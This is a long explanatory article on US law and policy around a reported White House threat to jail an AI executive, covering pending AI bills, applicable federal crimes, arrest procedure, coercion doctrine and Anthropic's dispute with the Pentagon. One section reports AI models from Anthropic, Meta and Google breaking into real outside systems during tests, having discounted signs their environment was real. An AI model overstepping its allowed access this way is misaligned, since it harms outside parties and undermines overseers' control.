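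Those shared features already provide much more than a threatening phone call does. A regulator with evaluators can look for problems without waiting for a tip. Its power to block a model would come from a statute, so a company would know who had made the decision and under what authority. The company could normally challenge that decision in court, whereas an executive who gets a threatening call has no decision to appeal.

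The proposals differ in how much they demand:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the mildest in one important respect: it sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could evaluate a model and block it, but companies would not have a federal standard to build to.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This reverses the order of events in Trump's story. The company would have to satisfy the government first, and silence from the government would not count as permission.
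- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what Amodei asks for. Its evaluators could also see problems that approval before release would catch late or not at all, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. On the day of the Accord, Trump brushed aside the question of who is accountable for an AI agent's crimes. Under the liability provision, the developer would have to pay for the damage, even if nobody at the company had intended it.

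Supporters of Trump's approach have some fair replies. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a very long time if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei believes, and prosecutors would have to cope until then. The draft's power to limit the growth of capabilities is also the provision most vulnerable to the argument about China. Under the MONITOR Act, too, a slow or timid regulator could do real damage by leaving an application undecided for a year.

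These proposals would also leave room for the president's judgment. The president can fire the Commerce secretary, and one who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint a secretary who agrees. This problem is worst for the FRONTIER Act, because without binding standards there is little to hold the regulator to. But a president would still find it harder to sway an agency that must publish its reasons than to make, or not make, a private call.

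### The case for existing law, enforced in court

Some people oppose new AI rules but also don't want officials to govern by making demands over the phone. They argue that courts can apply existing laws on fraud, hacking, discrimination and dangerous products whether or not AI is involved. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made the classic version of this argument about the internet in 1996. He said that a course on "cyberspace law" made as little sense as one on "the law of the horse", because the general law of sales and injuries better serves people who sell horses or get kicked by them.

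Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known defenders of this approach to AI. In May 2025 he testified to a House subcommittee in favour of a pause on new state rules for AI. Later that month, House Republicans passed a bill that included a ten-year pause but exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

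Thierer and the firm both rely on courts in their argument, though neither was writing about threats to jail executives. A private warning never reaches a court. When prosecutors bring a charge, they have to name an offence and produce evidence, and the defendant can answer. Other companies then learn from the outcome what the law forbids or allows. The fraud indictment the DOJ announced on 5 November is this kind of enforcement. The call Trump described the next day gave outsiders none of this information.

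Existing law has reached AI companies without the need for an AI statute. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a significant sum even for a very rich company, to settle a copyright claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

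In all these cases, though, the victims were still there to complain, and money could partly make up for the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when compensation after the fact is enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared making people pay for the harm a dangerous activity causes with regulating the activity beforehand, and identified four considerations that decide between them.

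Two considerations favour liability over regulation. If companies understand the risks of their work better than a regulator does, it makes sense to leave the precautions to them and hold them responsible for the results. Liability also costs less to administer, since courts only handle cases in which harm occurs, while a regulator must supervise everyone. Two other considerations favour regulation. A company can't pay for more harm than its assets can cover, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Some wrongdoers also escape liability because nobody can trace the harm back to them.

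AI companies understand their models better than officials do, which supports Thierer's side. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI draft, would narrow that gap but not close it. Existing law looks adequate on all four counts for ordinary harms such as false advertising. It looks hopeless for the catastrophes that worry Amodei, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. Defenders of existing law can reply that such catastrophes are unlikely. They may be right, but they would need to support that claim with evidence about AI rather than with the general virtues of courts.

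Defenders of existing law have a stronger argument when they say that new rules would favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments. A licence that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for Google but can keep a start-up out of the market. This objection is strongest against rules that require approval before release. Lawmakers can weaken it by covering only the most advanced models, which only rich companies can afford to train.

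In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Eleven months later, the DOJ announced a unit to fight AI crime. People who think general laws are sufficient may welcome the challenges to state AI laws. But the order is hard to reconcile with Trump's assurance that the government already has all the regulatory power it needs, since state rules like California's are part of the power that existing law provides.

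### Where the three views part

All three views give prosecutors some role. They differ first on the legal basis for a call like the one Trump described. If the executive's "something bad" was a crime, people who rely on existing law will want to know why the DOJ did not charge it. If it was dangerous but legal, the officials were enforcing a rule that Congress had never passed, which is a strong argument for passing one. Trump's account makes sense only if criminal law happens to cover the kinds of conduct that make AI dangerous.

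They also disagree about threats. Trump treats the warning as ordinary law enforcement, and prosecutors do sometimes tell people that charges are coming. A supporter of standing law or open trials can accept that practice and still object when officials threaten jail to get something they could not get from a judge. Courts have had to distinguish between these two kinds of warning.

The remaining disagreement is about what companies do afterwards. Trump's evidence is one executive who "totally changed everything". Amodei and the bills' sponsors need lasting changes at every company that builds advanced models, including those whose leaders have never had a call. Thierer's side expects lawsuits and prosecutions to produce enough of that change. Whether they would is partly a factual question about how executives respond to the fear of punishment.

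## What an AI executive could be jailed for, and how quickly

No federal statute in force in December 2026 makes it a crime merely to build or release a dangerous AI system. If officials told an executive to get ready for jail, any charge would have had to be based on some other offence.

Congress sometimes makes dangerous technology a crime in itself. Anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Another statute allows up to 20 years for teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the particular student intends to use it that way. A company that releases a model to millions of strangers will rarely have that intent or knowledge, even if the model can teach people to make such weapons.

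The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies more directly to AI. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and allows up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. It punishes the person who knowingly publishes the image, so a company does not commit a crime under the act merely by building the image generator.

The president cannot create a crime alone. The Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal courts can punish only what Congress has made a crime. Congress has attached criminal penalties to some presidential orders, mostly on foreign trade and emergencies, but the June order on early access to models and the White House Accord are both voluntary, so a company commits no offence by ignoring them. The proposals now before Congress have not become law.

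### Crimes that could reach an executive

Prosecutors would therefore have to use crimes that Congress wrote for everyone. The main candidates are these:

| Crime | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Entering a computer without permission, for example to take information or cause damage | Meant to enter without permission; some versions also require intent to cause damage | 1 year for the simplest cases, commonly 5 or 10 for serious ones, and life if a deliberately damaging attack kills someone |
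| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | Intent to defraud | 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank |
| Securities fraud (15 U.S.C. 78ff; 18 U.S.C. 1348) | Deceiving investors | Wilful, with intent to deceive | 20 or 25 years, depending on the statute |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Lying to the federal government about something important to its work | Knew the statement was false and that making it was unlawful | 5 years in most cases |
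| Export violations (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Sending controlled technology abroad without a required licence | Wilful: knew the export was unlawful | 20 years |
| Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1831 and 1832) | Stealing valuable confidential information | Knew of the theft and meant to benefit someone other than the owner | 10 years, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government |

Judges rarely impose the maximum sentence. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, received just over 11 years for defrauding investors, although each count carried a maximum of 20 years.

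Fraud is the easiest of these crimes to imagine at an AI company, because executives often describe their products to investors. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the DOJ has charged an executive over allegedly false statements promoting AI. In one such case, in April 2025, New York prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing most of them by hand.

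An executive who told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed could face the same charge, but could avoid it by being frank. Investors who have read the warning in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, for example, will struggle to claim that the company hid the danger. Fraud law therefore gives a company a reason to disclose that a model is dangerous, but little reason to make it safer.

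Lying to the government may be the crime that matters most for AI safety. If an executive submits a model for government review and lies to federal evaluators by saying the model refused to help with a weapon, that lie can be a felony even though the review is voluntary. Saying nothing is safer, since courts generally convict people of concealing something only if they had a legal duty to reveal it. The result is rather perverse, because a company can avoid the risk of prosecution for lying to evaluators by staying out of the review.

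Prosecutors have already used export law to charge a senior figure in the AI hardware business. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they accuse three people, including Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, of conspiring to divert American-assembled servers containing advanced AI technology to China. The charges are allegations. The offence concerns where the servers were sent, so whether they were safe to use is irrelevant.

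Trade secret cases usually involve employees rather than their bosses. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets and of economic espionage for China's benefit. An executive could commit trade secret theft by hiring a competitor's engineer and asking for the competitor's files.

### An executive who meant no harm

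Trump doubted that the executive in his story had acted maliciously. That may not help the executive, because none of the crimes in the table requires malice. A person who knowingly ships banned chips to China is guilty even if they only wanted to meet a sales target.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require a defendant to act "knowingly", which means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. A defendant can act knowingly without knowing the law. In some regulated areas, including export controls, prosecutors must show that the defendant acted "willfully", which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

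Trump's remark could mean that the executive knew what was happening but had a decent reason for it, or that the executive didn't know. In the first case, several of the crimes remain possible. A false statement to a federal agency can still be a crime if the person making it only wanted to avoid an unfair delay. Breaking into a computer out of curiosity can also be a crime, although the DOJ has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. If the executive didn't know, most of the case would fail, because an honest mistake about a model's abilities is not fraud and a shipping error is not a wilful export violation.

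Knowledge is harder to prove when the technology is unpredictable because, as Just Security points out, a developer can argue that nobody could have known what a generative model would do. Prosecutors may then prefer a charge based on recklessness, which means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of. In a famous case, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto. Prosecutors argued that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford.

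Arizona prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

Recklessness cases sometimes succeed when the warnings are specific enough. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after the two dogs that she and her husband owned killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other animals about 30 times, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. An AI executive whose engineers had reported 30 dangerous incidents would be in a much worse position than one with no warning. However, a homicide of this kind is usually a state crime, which local prosecutors would charge. Trump's Justice Department could bring the charge only in a few places, such as federal land.

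### When an executive answers for the company

A company is criminally liable for what its employees do on the job if they act at least partly for its benefit. It can be fined but not jailed. To jail an executive, prosecutors must normally prove that the executive personally took part in the crime, ordered it, helped with it or conspired to commit it.

Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test for wilful blindness, an executive counts as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, such as refusing to read their email. An executive who never suspected anything does not meet this test, however badly the company was run.

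Executives are even harder to convict for crimes their customers commit. Suppose a fraudster uses a company's chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners. An accomplice must intend the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers are crooks is not enough. In 2014 the DOJ charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs because it kept carrying packages for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. By contrast, staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to hide what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two Backpage executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others.

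A company that sells the same chatbot to everybody looks more like FedEx than Backpage. It would look like Backpage if it tuned a model for scammers and taught them to get around its filters. No large AI company is known to have done anything like that.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is a well-known exception to the rule about personal fault. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined a total of $250, had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court held that prosecutors needed to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

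The *Park* doctrine, which holds the person in charge of a company responsible for violations such as a rat infestation, applies to laws that protect public welfare without requiring a guilty mind. It is used mainly under the food and drug statute, though courts have extended it to some environmental laws. The crimes in the table all require a guilty mind, so prosecutors could not use *Park* to avoid proving an AI executive's intent. Executives can also defend themselves by showing that they could not have prevented the violation. The penalties are usually light. A first offence under the food and drug statute carries at most a year in jail, and two egg producers whose company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 got three months each.

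Congress could write a similar rule for AI. Until it does, prosecutors can't jail the head of an AI company merely for having been in charge.

### State laws that impose fines

California and New York have passed laws specifically for developers of the most advanced models, but neither law includes jail terms for executives. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a safety plan, breaks its own plan, fails to report a serious incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

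These sums are small for the companies concerned. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. But the state laws cover conduct that federal criminal law does not. A developer that ignores its own safety plan violates SB 53 even if nobody intended any harm, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

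The federal government is not helping to enforce these laws. Trump ordered a task force to challenge them, and Pam Bondi, then attorney general, set it up in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

### AI models that broke into outside systems

The incidents of summer 2026 are a good test of federal criminal law because the conduct is fairly clear. Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian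 Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Nothing links these incidents to Trump's story.

If a human employee had deliberately done what the models did, prosecutors would have an ordinary intrusion case. But the statute applies to a "person", which it defines to include individuals, companies and other legal entities, and an AI model is none of these. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that someone other than the models intended the intrusion, and there are few people or companies that might have.

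The engineers who ran the test intended the model to break into its targets, but they believed these were practice machines that the company had a right to attack. If that belief was honest, they did not intend to enter anyone's computer without permission, even if they were careless in setting up the test. An executive several levels above them may not have known that the test was happening.

A prosecutor might try to treat the model like an employee and hold the company responsible for its behaviour. The prosecutor could cite Anthropic's conclusion that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Finding criminal intent in software would be a bold step for a court, and even then the company would be the defendant, so nobody would go to jail.

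The case changes if an executive knows about the problem and carries on. Suppose that after one escape the engineers report that the test machines are still connected to the internet, and the executive orders them to continue because fixing the connection would take a week. Prosecutors could argue that the executive knew further intrusions were practically certain and so intended them. The defence would reply that accepting a risk is different from intending a result. The statute partly supports the defence, because one version of the offence covers people who damage a computer recklessly, but only if they entered it intentionally.

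This argument is weaker against a company that took precautions. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites.

A cover-up would be much easier to prosecute than the intrusion. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after he hid hackers' theft of customer data. He received three years' probation. An AI executive who lied to the FBI about a model's escape would face similar legal risk, and prosecutors would not have to settle questions about the model's intentions.

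### The Super Intelligence Task Force

The task force the DOJ announced on 5 November 2026 does not change what counts as a crime. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026), based on the official news release, says the task force targets foreign governments and groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Two senior department officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

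An AI company could fit this description, but only if it had broken a law. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, spoke of prosecuting people "whose use of SI violates the law", and most of the people on the list use AI rather than make it.

The $129 million fraud indictment that the DOJ made public the same day fits this pattern. According to Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, the three men allegedly tricked accounting staff into sending large wire transfers. They allegedly impersonated company leaders, among others, and no one at an AI company was accused. Existing fraud law seems adequate for a case like this, since the alleged scheme would have been just as much a crime without AI.

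Weiss went further than Blanche, saying the department also had a responsibility to make sure companies have "vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". This is close to what AI safety advocates want. But no federal law requires such controls, so a prosecutor can't charge a company for lacking them.

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at businesses that develop, deploy or use AI. These programmes are the internal systems that companies use to prevent and detect crimes, and prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. In the announcement, Weiss recommended limiting what AI agents may do on their own, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent tests.

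This is sensible advice, and a company that follows it may be treated more leniently if an employee commits a crime. But EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the announcement is about compliance with existing law and sets no general standard for the technology. It therefore poses little risk to a company that has reckless safety practices but has committed no crime.

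### From a tip to a cell

Even if the executive in Trump's story had committed one of these crimes, the caller's threat of jail the next morning does not fit how federal cases normally work.

Criminal investigations often begin with a tip, as Trump said this one did. The FBI can look into a tip with very little evidence, but agents need specific facts before they open a full investigation. In business cases, they then collect emails and bank records, often through grand jury subpoenas, and interview employees. This can take months or years, but it can be much quicker if the informant brings the documents.

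To arrest someone, the government needs probable cause, meaning facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. An unsupported accusation that an executive is "doing something bad with AI" falls far short of this standard because it specifies no crime, and agents would have to check whether the informant was in a position to know.

Prosecutors with probable cause can proceed by complaint or by indictment. A complaint is faster. An agent swears to the main facts before a judge, who can issue an arrest warrant within hours if satisfied, and can even handle the request by telephone. For an indictment, at least 12 members of a grand jury must agree that there is probable cause. Prosecutors who start with a complaint must normally still obtain an indictment within 30 days of the arrest to pursue a felony.

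Agents can also arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe the person committed a felony. They generally need a warrant to arrest someone inside their home, and a judge must normally review the evidence within 48 hours of a warrantless arrest.

After the arrest, agents must bring the defendant before a judge without unnecessary delay, which usually means the same day or the next. The judge explains the charges and the defendant's rights, then decides whether to release the defendant. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, judges must release defendants before trial if some set of conditions would reasonably ensure that they return to court and do not endanger others. The Supreme Court has said that "liberty is the norm". Prosecutors can ask for detention in certain kinds of cases, or if they see a serious risk that the defendant will flee or obstruct justice.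 They can usually get up to three days, not counting weekends, to prepare for the hearing, while the defendant waits in custody.

A rich executive with a private plane and a foreign passport might therefore spend several nights in jail. But most executives with no criminal record go home to await trial, sometimes after pledging a large bond. American prosecutors had Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, arrested in the Bahamas in December 2022, a month after his company collapsed. A judge in New York released him on a $250 million bond the day after he arrived. A judge jailed him the following August after finding probable cause to believe he had tampered with witnesses.

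The government could have carried out a threat to jail the executive the next morning, but only if it already had a warrant or could get one overnight. The phone call would then be strange, because prosecutors who plan a surprise arrest don't warn the suspect, who might destroy files or leave the country. For the same reason, they often keep an indictment sealed until the arrest. In the $129 million case, police in Spain and Britain arrested the three men between June and September, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment only in November, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The men were still awaiting a decision on extradition at that point.

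When prosecutors trust a defendant to turn up, they call the defendant's lawyer and agree on a time and place for surrender. The defendant is often home by evening. A call of this kind could loosely match Trump's account, although his account includes an orange uniform and no lawyer. But an arranged surrender leads to a court appearance and normally a public charge, and no such charge is known in this case.

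A target letter is a still milder form of notice. It typically names the suspected offence, mentions the right to remain silent and warns the recipient not to destroy evidence, but it does not threaten jail the next morning. Trump received one on 16 July 2023 about his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. A grand jury indicted him on 1 August, and he appeared in court two days later and went home the same day. Prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election.

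If "jail" meant a prison sentence, the wait would be much longer. A grand jury indicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes in June 2018, and she remained free for nearly five years before reporting to prison in May 2023.

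## When a threat to prosecute is itself unlawful

Telling someone to expect jail is not unlawful in itself. Prosecutors do it every day when they negotiate guilty pleas, and the Supreme Court allows them to make very harsh threats.

The leading case is *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Kentucky prosecutors charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30, an offence that carried two to ten years. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If Hayes insisted on a trial, the prosecutor would use his two earlier felony convictions to charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused the deal, was convicted and was sentenced to life. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the prosecutor could constitutionally make this threat and carry it out, because he had probable cause for the heavier charge and could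 have brought it at the start.

Prosecutors may also ask for a change in behaviour. Companies often sign deferred prosecution agreements, under which the DOJ files a charge, suspends it while the company reforms, and then drops it. But these agreements name the offence and set out the facts, and prosecutors file them in court. In Trump's story, the executive reforms and avoids prosecution, but there is no agreement and no known charge.

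### Threats against speech

Lawyers use the word jawboning for government pressure that relies on persuasion or threats instead of formal legal action. Much of it is legal, since officials are free to argue with companies and criticise them. It becomes unconstitutional when officials coerce someone in order to suppress speech.

The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited a wholesaler to ask what it had done about the lists. The wholesaler withdrew the books, and four publishers sued.

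Rhode Island argued that distributors were free to ignore the notices. The Court rejected this argument because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officials. The commission had driven books out of shops without any judge deciding that they were obscene. By Trump's account, his administration explicitly threatened to jail the executive.

But the Court said that law enforcement officers could still consult distributors informally if they genuinely meant to help the distributors obey a valid obscenity law and avoid prosecution. That exception is the best legal support for a call like the one Trump described, provided the executive was about to break a valid law.

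Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which had found that insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, even though her agency had found real violations.

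The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, how the recipient took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A caller from the administration who tells someone they will be in jail by morning has clearly made a threat, but nothing in Trump's account indicates whether the caller was trying to suppress speech.

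*Vullo* also shows that officials can't defend such a threat just by proving that the target broke the law. Vullo could fine the insurers for their violations, but she could not use those violations to make them cut ties with the NRA. Similarly, officials could prosecute an AI company for an export offence, but they couldn't offer to overlook the offence if the chief executive stopped criticising the president.

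### Why victims often cannot sue

The NRA's case established an important legal principle, but the NRA will probably get no money from it. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Federal officials are even harder to sue. Vullo was a state official, and a federal statute lets people claim damages from state officials for retaliating against their speech. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow such claims against federal officers. An executive could still ask a judge to order federal officials to stop, but would have to show a real risk of future harm. An executive who gave in on the night of the call may not face that risk.

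People affected by a threat against someone else may not be able to sue over it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The platforms had been moderating such posts for their own reasons before much of the pressure began, so the plaintiffs had to show that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again.

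Officials occasionally provide this kind of proof by publicly taking credit. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, from its store. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced that the Justice Department had demanded the removal "and Apple did so". The app's developer sued two months later and could cite her statement as evidence. A researcher who lost access to a model because of the jail warning could cite only Trump's remark that an unnamed person "totally changed everything".

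### Retaliatory and vindictive prosecution

If an executive ignores a threat and the DOJ then brings charges, the executive may argue that the prosecution is retaliation, but the Supreme Court has made this claim difficult to win.

William Moore ran a Texas company that made machines for reading addresses on mail. He lobbied against the Postal Service's preferred technology, and postal inspectors investigated him. Prosecutors charged him in 1988, but after six weeks of trial the judge acquitted him because there was no direct evidence that he had committed a crime. Moore sued the inspectors. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that he had to prove there had been no probable cause for the charges. The Court reasoned that the inspectors might have wanted revenge, but a prosecutor had made the decision to charge. If the evidence would have justified that decision, it is hard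 to show that the inspectors' motive caused it.

The Court extended the rule to arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019). Police had arrested Russell Bartlett at a winter sports festival in Alaska, and he said that an officer told him, "bet you wish you would have talked to me now." He lost because the officers had probable cause. The Court allowed an exception when objective evidence shows that police don't arrest other people for the same conduct. Its example was a critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at an intersection where jaywalking rarely leads to arrest.

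These rules favour the government because probable cause requires much less evidence than a conviction. A large AI company makes thousands of statements to investors and agencies and ships equipment worldwide, so a determined investigator could quite possibly find probable cause for something. If so, an official who wanted to punish the company for its opinions would have a good chance of defeating a later retaliation claim.

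A defendant can also ask the trial judge to throw out the charges as vindictive. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner appealed against a conviction for a minor assault, and the prosecutor responded by charging him with a felony over the same fight. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process, because people must be able to appeal without fear that the state will respond with a more serious charge. The defence can succeed even when the prosecutor had probable cause. But judges rarely accept it for decisions made before trial, when prosecutors have many legitimate reasons to change a charge. It also does not help someone whom the government threatens but never charges, like the executive in Trump's story.

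### The White House and individual cases

Trump said "we" made the call, which could mean the White House. For almost half a century, DOJ rules discouraged White House staff from getting involved in individual cases.

The rules were a response to Richard Nixon. In 1971, for example, Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. After the Watergate scandal, Attorney General Griffin Bell announced in 1978 that White House staff who wanted to discuss a particular case must go through the department's most senior officials, to shield ordinary prosecutors from pressure. Later attorneys general from both parties kept versions of this policy. Merrick Garland's July 2021 version allowed the department to tell the White House about a criminal case only if the president needed the information for official duties and sharing it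 was appropriate for law enforcement.

Under rules like these, a White House aide who received a tip about an AI executive would have given it to the White House counsel, who could pass it to the attorney general. The aide would not have telephoned the executive. But these policies are memos, not statutes, and the people who issue them can withdraw or ignore them.

In his second term Trump has openly intervened in individual cases. In April 2025 he ordered investigations of two former officials, Chris Krebs and Miles Taylor, who had contradicted or criticised him. That September he publicly urged Bondi to act against three opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey. A grand jury indicted Comey five days later. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor's appointment was invalid, and did not decide whether the prosecution was vindictive.

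In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the DOJ had threatened him with indictment over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressure to cut interest rates. Trump said he knew nothing about it. Whoever was right, by 2026 the old rules gave outsiders little reason to assume the White House had stayed out of a sensitive case.

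The Supreme Court had also strengthened the president's position in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The case arose from Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election, which included pressing DOJ officials to investigate supposed fraud. The Court held that a president has absolute immunity from criminal charges over such discussions, even if he asks for a sham investigation, because deciding whom to investigate and prosecute belongs to the executive branch.

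If Trump told the attorney general to have someone threaten an AI executive, prosecutors could therefore not charge him for that instruction. It is less certain whether they could charge him for calling the executive himself. The Court gave presidents at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and left it to lower courts to examine Trump's dealings with people outside the federal government. But the decision does not make an unlawful threat lawful. An official who carries out the president's instruction does not share his immunity, and a judge can still dismiss charges against the executive or order the agencies to stop.

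### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the best available comparison with the jail warning, because Trump made his threat in public and courts have examined what his officials did. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of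 government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as essential to national security in the second.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted his order to federal agencies to drop Anthropic and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not "helpful" during a six-month phase-out.

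Trump named no offence, and it is hard to think of one. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but Hegseth had only talked about using that act. Trump was also threatening to punish Anthropic if it failed to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which Amodei had already repeatedly offered to do. No criminal charge is known to have followed.

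About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day later, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

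Anthropic sued, and Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

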